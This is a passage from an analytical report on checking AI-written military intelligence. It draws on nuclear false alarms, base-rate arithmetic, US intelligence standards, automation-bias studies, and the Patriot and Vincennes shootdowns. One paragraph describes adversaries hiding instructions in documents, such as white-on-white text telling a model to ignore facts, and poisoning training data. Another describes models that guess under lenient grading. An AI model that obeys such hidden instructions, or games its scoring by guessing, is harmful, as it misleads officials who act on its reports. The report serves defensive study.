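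This alarm therefore reached a higher level than the American ones, but how close Yeltsin came to a decision is unclear. He told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in control. Specialists still dispute how serious the episode was, and accounts that say Russia was minutes from launching go beyond the evidence.

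### Why caught alarms can mislead

Independent sensors were the most reliable of these checks. They showed that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, including one in which NORAD's staff could at first see nothing wrong. Implausible details helped in June 1980 and in 1983, but the false attack of November 1979 looked realistic, and in 1995 a lone missile matched what Russian planners feared. Catching the errors also required someone who was free to doubt the machine. The duty officer in October 1979 could delay a call that the procedures required, and Petrov could reject his own computer's alarm. The conferences made it routine to question an alarm, which is probably safer than relying on one officer's judgment.

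We can study these alarms partly because they were all caught. If officers had believed a false warning and launched missiles, there might have been no inquiry afterward. To study errors that weren't caught, we have to look at conventional weapons. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries hit allied aircraft in 2003.

The number of serious cases is also small. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, four warnings reached a threat assessment conference, and officers resolved all four correctly. A procedure that failed half the time would still get four in a row right about once in sixteen tries. The 147 lower-level assessments are further evidence, but many of them were probably easy. The records are also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by its own equipment, and its spokesmen guessed that there were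 two or three a year. In 1985, GAO testified that the false events "have not stopped."

Officials at the time were more confident than this record justifies. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, replied that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Sagan's criticism seems right. None of the American alarms came during an acute confrontation, so they provide little evidence of how the officers would have behaved in one.

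Brown also worried about the opposite danger, that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data like that of June 3. They had noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong. They also defended SAC for starting its bombers' engines early, since bombers have only minutes to escape and crews can shut the engines down again. But an adversary may see such precautions without knowing the reason for them. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could trigger a Soviet one, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

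### A written report may have no second instrument

In both American alarms, the sensors were right and the error arose later, in the computers. Officers caught it by going back to the sensors, and a similar check seems to have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship. As part of its repairs, NORAD stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings. Agencies could likewise give unreviewed AI drafts a distinct format.

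Checking whether the inputs support the conclusion is harder. If a satellite reports 200 missiles, radar should soon detect 200 objects, so an empty screen is strong evidence that there is no attack. But if an AI system reports that a ship is carrying nuclear components, there may be no other instrument that would detect them, and an agency could easily have no other information about the cargo even if the report were true. The lack of confirmation is then a reason to keep looking, but it does not show that the report is false. A second language model reading the same intercept is not an independent check, because it could make the same mistake, as could a second satellite looking at the same clouds.

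Errors in AI-written text are less likely to contain implausible details that give them away. In June 1980 the faulty chip produced nonsense, such as reports that missiles had already landed when no one had noticed any impact. A language model's fluent mistakes are more like the test data of November 1979. The source of an AI error is also harder to find because, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out, people do not normally know how a system reaches its conclusions. NORAD's engineers could trace the false numbers to one piece of equipment, even though they later failed to make the chip malfunction again.

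The duty officers also had constant practice, assessing about two possible threats a week and learning the outcome within minutes. Readers of AI-generated intelligence may never find out which reports were false, so they have little chance to learn what a false one looks like. However, they usually have more time than Petrov did and can often consult source documents.

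## How can an AI-written report be checked?

How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely its claim was beforehand and how often its source gets such claims wrong. Simple arithmetic shows why one alarming report is rarely enough. The numbers below are illustrative because real ones for smuggled cargo and the tools that look for it are not public.

### What a single flag is worth

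Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 carries components for a nuclear weapons program. A tool that reads shipping records flags 95 percent of those ships, but it also flags 1 percent of innocent ones. An agency runs it on 100,000 ships:

- 100 ships carry the cargo, and the tool flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 ships are innocent, and the tool flags 999 of them.
- Of the 1,094 flagged ships, 95 are guilty, which is about 8.7 percent.

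The "95 percent" is the chance that the tool will flag a guilty ship, which is easily mistaken for the chance that a flagged ship is guilty. As in the search for missile launchers, most flags are false because real cases are so rare. A flag still raises the probability that a ship is guilty from 0.1 percent to 8.7 percent. With cargo this dangerous, that is a good reason to watch the ship and pull its documents, but not to board it.

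Now suppose the agency makes a second check that is equally accurate and independent, meaning that its errors are unrelated to the tool's. It might ask an informant who watched the crew load the ship. This check correctly flags 95 percent of the 95 guilty ships, or about 90, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999 innocent ones, or about 10. Both checks have now flagged roughly 100 ships, about 90 of them guilty, so the probability of guilt rises to about 90 percent. If the informant clears the ship instead, the probability drops to about 0.5 percent.

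Each independent check that points to guilt multiplies the odds that a ship is guilty by 95, the 95 percent rate at which it flags guilty ships divided by the 1 percent rate at which it flags innocent ones. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 95 to 999 after the tool's flag, and reach 9,025 to 999, or about nine to one, after the informant's report.

Asking the same model again about the same documents is much less useful, because it will probably repeat most of its mistakes. The table shows what happens if a second check confirms 95 percent of the guilty ships but repeats some share of the tool's false alarms.

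| Share of the tool's false alarms that the second check repeats | Chance that a ship flagged twice is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 47 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent |

Even if a check avoids half of the tool's mistakes, the ship is still probably innocent. Another company's model might avoid about half, more, or fewer. Its different training could help it avoid some mistakes, but it could repeat others because it uses the same intercept.

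The starting probability matters just as much. Analysts usually have a reason for picking a ship, and if earlier intelligence had put the chance at 1 in 20, a single flag would raise it to about 83 percent. That figure holds only if the earlier intelligence is separate from the data the tool uses. If an intercept made the analyst suspicious and the tool flags the ship because of the same intercept, the calculation counts that intercept twice.

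This arithmetic is harder to apply to chatbots than to classifiers, because each question is different and there may be no error rate for that kind of question. An officer can't calculate the probability that a chatbot is right about a cargo list, but can still ask how common such cargo is and whether the second source could have made the same mistake as the first.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several sources. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2023), a newspaper for the US military, describes an example. After the bombing of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza in October 2023, many social media posts and news reports blamed Israel, and AI systems that monitor such platforms sent alerts to policymakers. Whoever was responsible, repeating the claim did not add evidence for it. The same article describes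 how military and political leaders received AI-powered alerts on October 23 that US service members had died in an attack on a base in Iraq or Syria. Information from the ground showed that nobody had died. This check was unusually strong because the military can account for its own personnel.

AI-generated intelligence could make circular reporting more common. Suppose a model misreads an intercept about a ship, and an analyst files the resulting report. A week later, another analyst asks a model to summarize everything the agency holds on the ship, and the model produces a second report that cites the first. Both reports have proper references, so a commander who reads them sees agreement, even though both rely on a single intercept that nobody has reread. Analysts can guard against this by tracing every report back to its original material and counting those origins instead of the reports.

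### What the US standards demand

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the main rules for their analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of "tradecraft," the working methods of analysts. Four matter most for checking an AI draft. A report should describe the quality of its sources, including their age and the possibility of deception. It should also explain how uncertain its main judgments are, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternatives. The other five standards cover relevance, clear argument, consistency with earlier judgments, accuracy and visual material.

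The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent. In the illustrative example, an analyst with only the tool's flag would have to write that the ship was "very unlikely" to be carrying nuclear components. After the informant's report, the analyst could write "very likely." Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Under the accuracy standard, they also should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

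A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. Analysts must add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, and should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the sources, including which matter most and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting." Analysts who followed these rules carefully would catch most circular reporting. Analysts must also keep records of sources that might disappear, such as a chat transcript, for at least a year. This rule predates modern chatbots, but it would make sense to apply it to them.

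Two limits in the sourcing directive matter for urgent warnings. It covers only the types of report that agencies have designated, and it is unclear whether the false report about the Chinese ship was one of them. It also lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, as long as the agency reissues the report with sources within 30 days. That exception is reasonable for a warning that can't wait, but a boarding party could act on the report weeks before the endnotes arrived, and noticing a missing or mismatched source might have stopped the boarding.

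ODNI added rules for citing AI in December 2024, as part of a standard on public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers both classification models and generative AI. According to Pangea Research, which explains intelligence standards to practitioners, it calls for enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. That includes the model version and prompt for a chatbot, and the accuracy rate and the threshold the analyst chose for image recognition. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also give the data's origin and any changes made to it.

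Pangea Research describes this approach as treating AI tools as sources. The approach encourages disclosure, but it could mislead readers about how many sources a report has. A chatbot that reads an intercept about a cargo has no access to the cargo, so it is closer to a translator than to a witness. A report that lists both the intercept and the chatbot still has one source.

The newest rule is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines signed on January 17, three days before leaving office as director of national intelligence. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, keep a registry of models, and set up a process for responding to inaccurate outputs. They must also keep a trail from inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent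 practicable." Staff must be able to challenge and reject AI recommendations, and must remain accountable for the resulting analysis.

The directive has wide exceptions. Agencies need not tell recipients about AI's role if operational or security considerations prevent it. They may waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. So if an analyst pasted public shipping records into a free chatbot, the labeling rule would not apply, although the general standards for analysis still would.

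The directive may also change, since ODNI's *Policies* lists the intelligence community's policies as under review for compliance with executive direction.

These rules mostly govern what a report must contain and disclose. None of them sets a test that an AI-written sentence must pass before a commander acts on it, such as having a second person read the cited intercept. They are therefore consistent with CNN's finding that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Schuler notes that the Pentagon has its own principles, which require AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, but those are general too. The ODNI directives also apply only to the intelligence community as the law defines it. A military command is not automatically part of that community, so the directives may not have applied to the analyst who wrote the ship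 report.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. GAO recommended that the department address its staffing needs and define who does what in the forum meant to settle such issues.

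### Meeting the standards on paper

Reviewers have long judged the work behind a report partly by its form. A careful paragraph on alternative explanations took effort to write, so an analyst who included one had probably thought about them. A language model can produce the same paragraph with almost no effort, which makes it weaker evidence that anyone considered the alternatives.

| The standards ask for | What a model can write in seconds | What a person still has to check |
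|---|---|---|
| A description of source quality | "A reliable source with direct access" | Whether the original report describes the source that way |
| A probability and a confidence level | "Likely" and "moderate confidence" | What evidence those words rest on |
| Information separate from judgment | Some sentences that begin with "We assess" | Whether the other sentences match the documents |
| Alternative explanations | Two short paragraphs dismissing them | Whether anyone looked for evidence in their favor |
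| Citations | Neat endnotes | Whether each document exists and supports the sentence |

In the ship case, a model could easily have met the standard on alternatives in form by adding that the cargo might be ordinary industrial equipment. Meeting it in substance would have required finding out who made the equipment, who had ordered it and whether the buyer had any ordinary use for it.

This problem is older than AI. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that tradecraft can become a "performative" exercise. Agencies also score samples of their reports against the standards. In a critique of ODNI's rating scale, van Gelder (2019) asked whether two raters would give the same report the same score and whether high scores go to better analysis. If raters mostly reward visible features, such as a tidy section on alternatives, AI drafts could raise the scores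 without making the reports more accurate.

The accuracy standard is the hardest to meet only superficially. But reviewers often can't tell whether a judgment was accurate until later events confirm or refute it, and by then someone may have acted on it.

### Why models state falsehoods so fluently

A language model can learn what a kind of fact looks like without learning the facts themselves. A model trained on many descriptions of fighter aircraft learns that a combat radius is a number of a certain size followed by a unit. It can then produce such a number for an aircraft whose real combat radius was not in its training data.

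The way developers grade models can make this worse, because training that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10 percent chance of being right should then guess, because it might gain a point and can't lose one. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the average score from guessing would be 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of being right, so the model should guess only when that chance is above half.

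Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives figures of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

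The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate." It is the share of questions a model gets wrong or declines to answer on which it gives a false answer, not the share of all its answers that are false. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent gives about 18 false answers to the other 30 questions and declines to answer 12. The one with a rate of 4 percent gives about one false answer and declines to answer 29. A model that gives no correct answers can therefore score zero by declining every question. The firm also ran the models at different effort settings, so small differences in the rate mean little.

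The test doesn't show how often a model would misread an intercept or a cargo list, because summarizing documents is a different task from recalling facts. The error rate could be higher or lower. But the range from 4 to 59 percent shows that frequent guessing is avoidable. An agency can choose a model that more often answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, but its analysts will then have to accept more reports with gaps.

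Zhang Xianzhe, who works at the Chengdu institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter, raised the same problem in June 2026 in a journal run by a state arms company. According to MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), an aviation blog's summary of a South China Morning Post article, Zhang wrote that models can invent an aircraft's payload, speed or range and get radar frequencies wrong, and that such errors could lead to strategic miscalculation. If designers shape a stealth aircraft to evade the wrong radar frequencies, they might not learn of the mistake until a pilot flies it in combat. Zhang also thought that models were good at mining large amounts of data and analyzing the performance of weapons, so the paper is an argument for checking their output rather than avoiding them.

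### Planted information

A model can also summarize a document accurately and still mislead if the document contains a planted falsehood. After US strikes on Iran in early 2026, fake videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln appeared online, and one user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. Central Command replied that the missiles "didn't even come close," according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. The command could be sure because it was in contact with its own ship, but it would have found it much harder to refute a fake video of damage to an Iranian ship.

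Someone who plants a falsehood can also fake the corroboration for it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, a single AI system can run thousands of fake accounts, each with its own characteristics and posting habits. A model that searches social media for confirmation might find hundreds of apparent eyewitnesses in several languages, all run by one operator. This is the case in the bottom row of the table above, where the second check repeats nearly all of the false alarms.

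An adversary who expects a model to read a document can hide instructions in it that a human reader would never see, for example white text on a white background telling the model to ignore certain facts. An adversary could also publish false material in the hope that developers will use it in training, although the effect on one particular report would be hard to predict.

Planted information requires a different check from hallucination. An analyst can catch a hallucination by comparing the report with its source. If the source itself is false, the report will still match it, and the match may make the analyst more confident. The analyst then has to ask who controlled the source and whether they had a reason to lie. For example, shippers supply their own cargo lists, and a smuggler would be unlikely to declare nuclear components, so a clean list is weak evidence that a suspicious ship is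 harmless. An openly incriminating list should also raise doubts, because a real smuggler would have tried to avoid one. To settle the matter, the analyst would need evidence that the shipper could not easily fake, such as radiation readings or the testimony of someone who packed the crates.

Nothing in the public accounts of the ship incident suggests that anyone planted the false cargo. But the incident showed adversaries that an AI-written report could get aircraft launched.

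### How good are the proposed remedies?

Specialists in the US intelligence community have proposed marking the parts of a report that AI produced, recording the prompts, using several models, keeping formal procedures for dissent, and auditing reports that turn out to be wrong. No public trial seems to have compared how well analysts catch false AI-written intelligence with and without these measures, and the best evidence for any of them is indirect.

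**Marking AI text** is the easiest check. A label would probably have helped in the ship case, but labels will become less useful as AI spreads. If the CIA puts AI assistants into all its analytic platforms, nearly every report may carry the same label, and readers will learn to ignore it. A more useful mark would show which sentences a model wrote and which of those a named person had compared with the source. That takes longer, and the record of human checks depends on people being honest about what they have read.

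**Keeping prompts and source links** has the strongest case. The Cipher Brief article calls for the standards to cover prompts, data inputs and the reasons for choosing a model. A saved prompt can reveal a leading question, which matters because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. "What is this ship carrying?" and "Which of these items could be for a nuclear program?" may produce very different reports from the same list. A link to the exact line of a document, instead of the whole file, would let a reader check a claim in a minute. Going back to the source exposed both the false ship report and NORAD's false alarms, though these are only a few cases. Many readers aren't cleared to see the original intercept, so someone who is must check it for them.

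**Using several models** helps when they disagree. If one model reports nuclear components and another reports pump parts, an analyst knows to read the list. Agreement is weaker evidence, for the reasons in the table. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they may all misread an ambiguous abbreviation in the same way. An agency could measure how often its models share errors by testing them on old cases with known answers. That figure would show which row of the table applies and be more useful than each model's accuracy alone.

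**Alternative analysis**, the deliberate testing of other explanations, only works if the person doing it is free to reach a different conclusion. A model can list alternatives faster than any team, but if the prompt asks for "alternatives to our assessment," it may produce weak ones that make the original look better. A fairer test is to give a second analyst the raw documents without the draft and ask what they show. This takes a skilled person some hours, so agencies could reserve it for reports that might lead to the use of force.

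**Audit logs** could help reviewers count how often AI-generated reports are wrong, though they come too late to stop a false one. Nobody has that count yet, so nobody can say whether the ship report was a rare error or one of hundreds. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of reports, including those that never caused trouble, because a log of known failures leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. Logs would also help agencies withdraw false reports. ODNI has had a policy on revised and recalled intelligence products since 2020. With AI, a recall has to reach the people who read the report and every database that a model might search, or the false claim could reappear in a later summary.

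All these measures depend on people who know the subject well enough to question a fluent sentence. Junior analysts usually gain that knowledge by writing drafts that senior colleagues criticize in detail. If models write the first drafts, agencies will need another way to train the people who check them.

The rules also apply only within government. The Cipher Brief article points out that leaders can now get analysis from a growing number of commercial AI services, and that a shrinking share of what they see comes from intelligence agencies. A minister who asks a chatbot about a ship gets an answer that has no confidence level or endnotes and that no one has reviewed.

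### The case for checking with AI

There is a strong argument that AI can also improve checking, because a model can compare every sentence with its sources, while human reviewers often check only a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sentence in a 40-sentence draft has no support in the sources. A busy supervisor who checks five sentences has a 12.5 percent chance of picking that one. Now suppose a model checks all 40, with an 80 percent chance of flagging the unsupported sentence and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. It would wrongly flag about two, so the supervisor would have roughly three sentences to check instead of five and would be more than six times as likely to find the error.

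Checking a sentence against a document is easier than writing an assessment. A model can check whether a cargo list includes an item mentioned in the report without expertise in nuclear programs. To make the checking model less likely to repeat the drafting model's errors, an agency can show it only the sentence and the source, without the drafting model's reasoning. After its false alarms of 1980, NORAD took a similar step by installing software that compared each outgoing warning with the data behind it.

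The Cipher Brief article also argues that AI tools can test alternative hypotheses at scale. Analysts are supposed to check their conclusions against contradictory reports, but doing this by hand takes so long that they can test only a few. For the ship, a model could search years of reporting for the same equipment on other vessels and find how often the buyer turned out to be a factory. That would give the analyst something close to the base rate, which people tend to forget. A model could also trace the references in a stack of reports and show that seven of them go back to one intercept.

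In each of these uses, a person can quickly confirm the result. If a model flags a sentence as unsupported, the analyst can open the document and look. A result that flags nothing is dangerous, because a checker that misses one error in five can pass a report that still contains errors, and a supervisor who treats that result as proof may stop reading the sources at all. An AI checker also works only with the material an agency already has, so if the only document about a cargo is false, someone has to inspect the cargo itself.

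## Do officials trust machines too much or too little?

Anyone who checks an AI-generated report must be willing to doubt it, but someone who doubts every report will also reject real warnings. Researchers have looked for both automation bias, which is trusting machines too much, and algorithm aversion, which is trusting them too little. Most of their evidence comes from the public and military cadets, and very little comes from the officials who would decide whether to board a ship. Two air-defense accidents add evidence about trained crews, who in both cases had very little time and fired on an aircraft they had wrongly identified.

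### Advice from an algorithm or a person

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether military aircraft were friendly or hostile. About 1,000 came from each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They first completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

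After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member and could change their answers. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants received no advice in about one round in nine.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often. But when the adviser was still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more often than the human did, so people seem to be more forgiving of an unfinished algorithm than of a human trainee.

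Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice varied with how much they knew about AI. They combined familiarity, factual knowledge and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

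The evidence is thinner at the expert end of the curve. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum, and only 25 out of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer can also be sensible. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped people use that advice more wisely. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

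### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
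| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They were also better at the task, so they needed less help, but the gap remains in the third row, where the estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

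Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion too, but found no real difference. They conclude that people in both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but that conclusion looks doubtful. About half the advice was correct, so discounting good advice in 44 percent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already chosen the right answer and kept it. The number of rounds fits this explanation. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. If it covered only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, as the paper describes, it should include about half that many. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that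 their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

The finding about wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is unclear. Training may have made the cadets more careful, or West Point may attract and select careful people. The members of the public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were common. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, so it could not show whether they miss a threat when the machine gives no alert.

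Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as "extensively tested" as for the other one, while the public responded almost the same way to both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were well calibrated, meaning that their trust matched the system's reliability. Relying on such descriptions is sensible when they are accurate, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about as often as the other one. An officer with the same habit could be misled by a contractor's claims or by a false report in an official format.

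### Patriot: a crew trained to trust the system

Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as threats or friendly aircraft. Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet descending toward its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the Patriot crew. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

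*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could fit them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its soldiers could not see the wider air picture. Patriot crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

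Patriot also misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile during the campaign and shot it down, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. Hawley thought that Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged people to trust it without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied."

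The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, pointed to the same base-rate problem that makes most flags for rare cargo false alarms. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack better than this campaign, and recommended giving operators more control. But automation also had benefits. Eight of the nine engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. A crew that routinely waited to check whether an apparent missile was a jet might have been killed by a real missile.

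The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado largely because they had been instructed to trust the system more than its accuracy warranted. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of organizational instruction from an individual's automation bias. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures. Hawley likewise warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do. A more skeptical soldier at the same screen would still have had one minute, no answer to the query and no link to the wider air picture.

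### Vincennes: the reading that nobody checked

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present the incident as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under stress, rejected that identification.

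The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of it that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft." Aegis did measure the altitude correctly. Its recordings show the airliner climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit, while members of the ship's crew reported that it was descending toward them.

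The Vincennes crew's first mistake was to misread a machine. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport shared with military aircraft. A sailor sent an identification query and received a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had left the query aimed at the airport while the airliner flew on. The ship's Aegis system itself never linked the code to the airliner.

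Once the crew believed that an F-14 was approaching, they interpreted later information to fit. One sailor began calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to match their expectations. Investigators also thought he might have been reading out the shrinking distance to the aircraft, which others heard as altitude. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at his own console, and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them."

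The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he relied on did not show altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited until it was about ten miles away.

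The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Crowe doubted it, because an attacker could also have struck from the airliner's true altitude. Both men were judging their own forces, and the inquiry recommended no discipline. But the finding that the airliner was climbing is based on recorded data and matches what the crew of the Sides saw.

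The Vincennes case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, since the inquiry describes nobody who saw the correct altitude and rejected it because it came from a computer. The adviser trusted his shipmates and did not check his console. An order to be more skeptical of machines would not have helped him, and an order to trust them more could have helped only if it had led him to check.

### Why accurate machines can make people careless

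Reliable systems can encourage automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people learn from experience whether checking is worth the effort. An analyst who checks 20 summaries a week from a tool that gets one in 1,000 wrong will find about one error a year. The analyst may then stop checking, which would seem reasonable until the tool got something important wrong.

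A more accurate tool may not reduce the mistakes in an agency's reports if reviewers stop checking its work. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 percent of its reports and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, so 2 percent of the reports go out with a mistake. If a new version is wrong in only 2 percent but reviewers stop checking, 2 percent still go out with a mistake, though the agency saves the reviewers' time. The result could be worse if the remaining errors occur mostly in unusual cases, because a crisis is likely to be unusual.

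People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research that people distrust a system after it fails, even if it is usually highly reliable, and that they become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Officers who remember the false report about the Chinese ship might therefore dismiss an accurate warning about the next ship.

### What time pressure does

Earlier studies, as Horowitz and Kahn summarize them, link tight deadlines to more automation bias. Their own results are consistent with this but cannot isolate the effect of time, because participants in the harder rounds had less time, saw less of the aircraft and had already completed the easier rounds. In the harder rounds, they were about four percentage points more likely to change their answers, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Pressure may therefore make people rely more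 on advice from any source.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and relied on their system, as they had been trained to do. The officers of the Vincennes had slightly longer and relied on one another. In both cases, the lack of time made it harder to notice that the first identification was wrong. More time would probably have saved the Tornado. It is less certain that it would have saved the airliner, because the Vincennes crew had already spent several minutes fitting new information to their first mistake.

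### From aircraft in a survey to reports in a crisis

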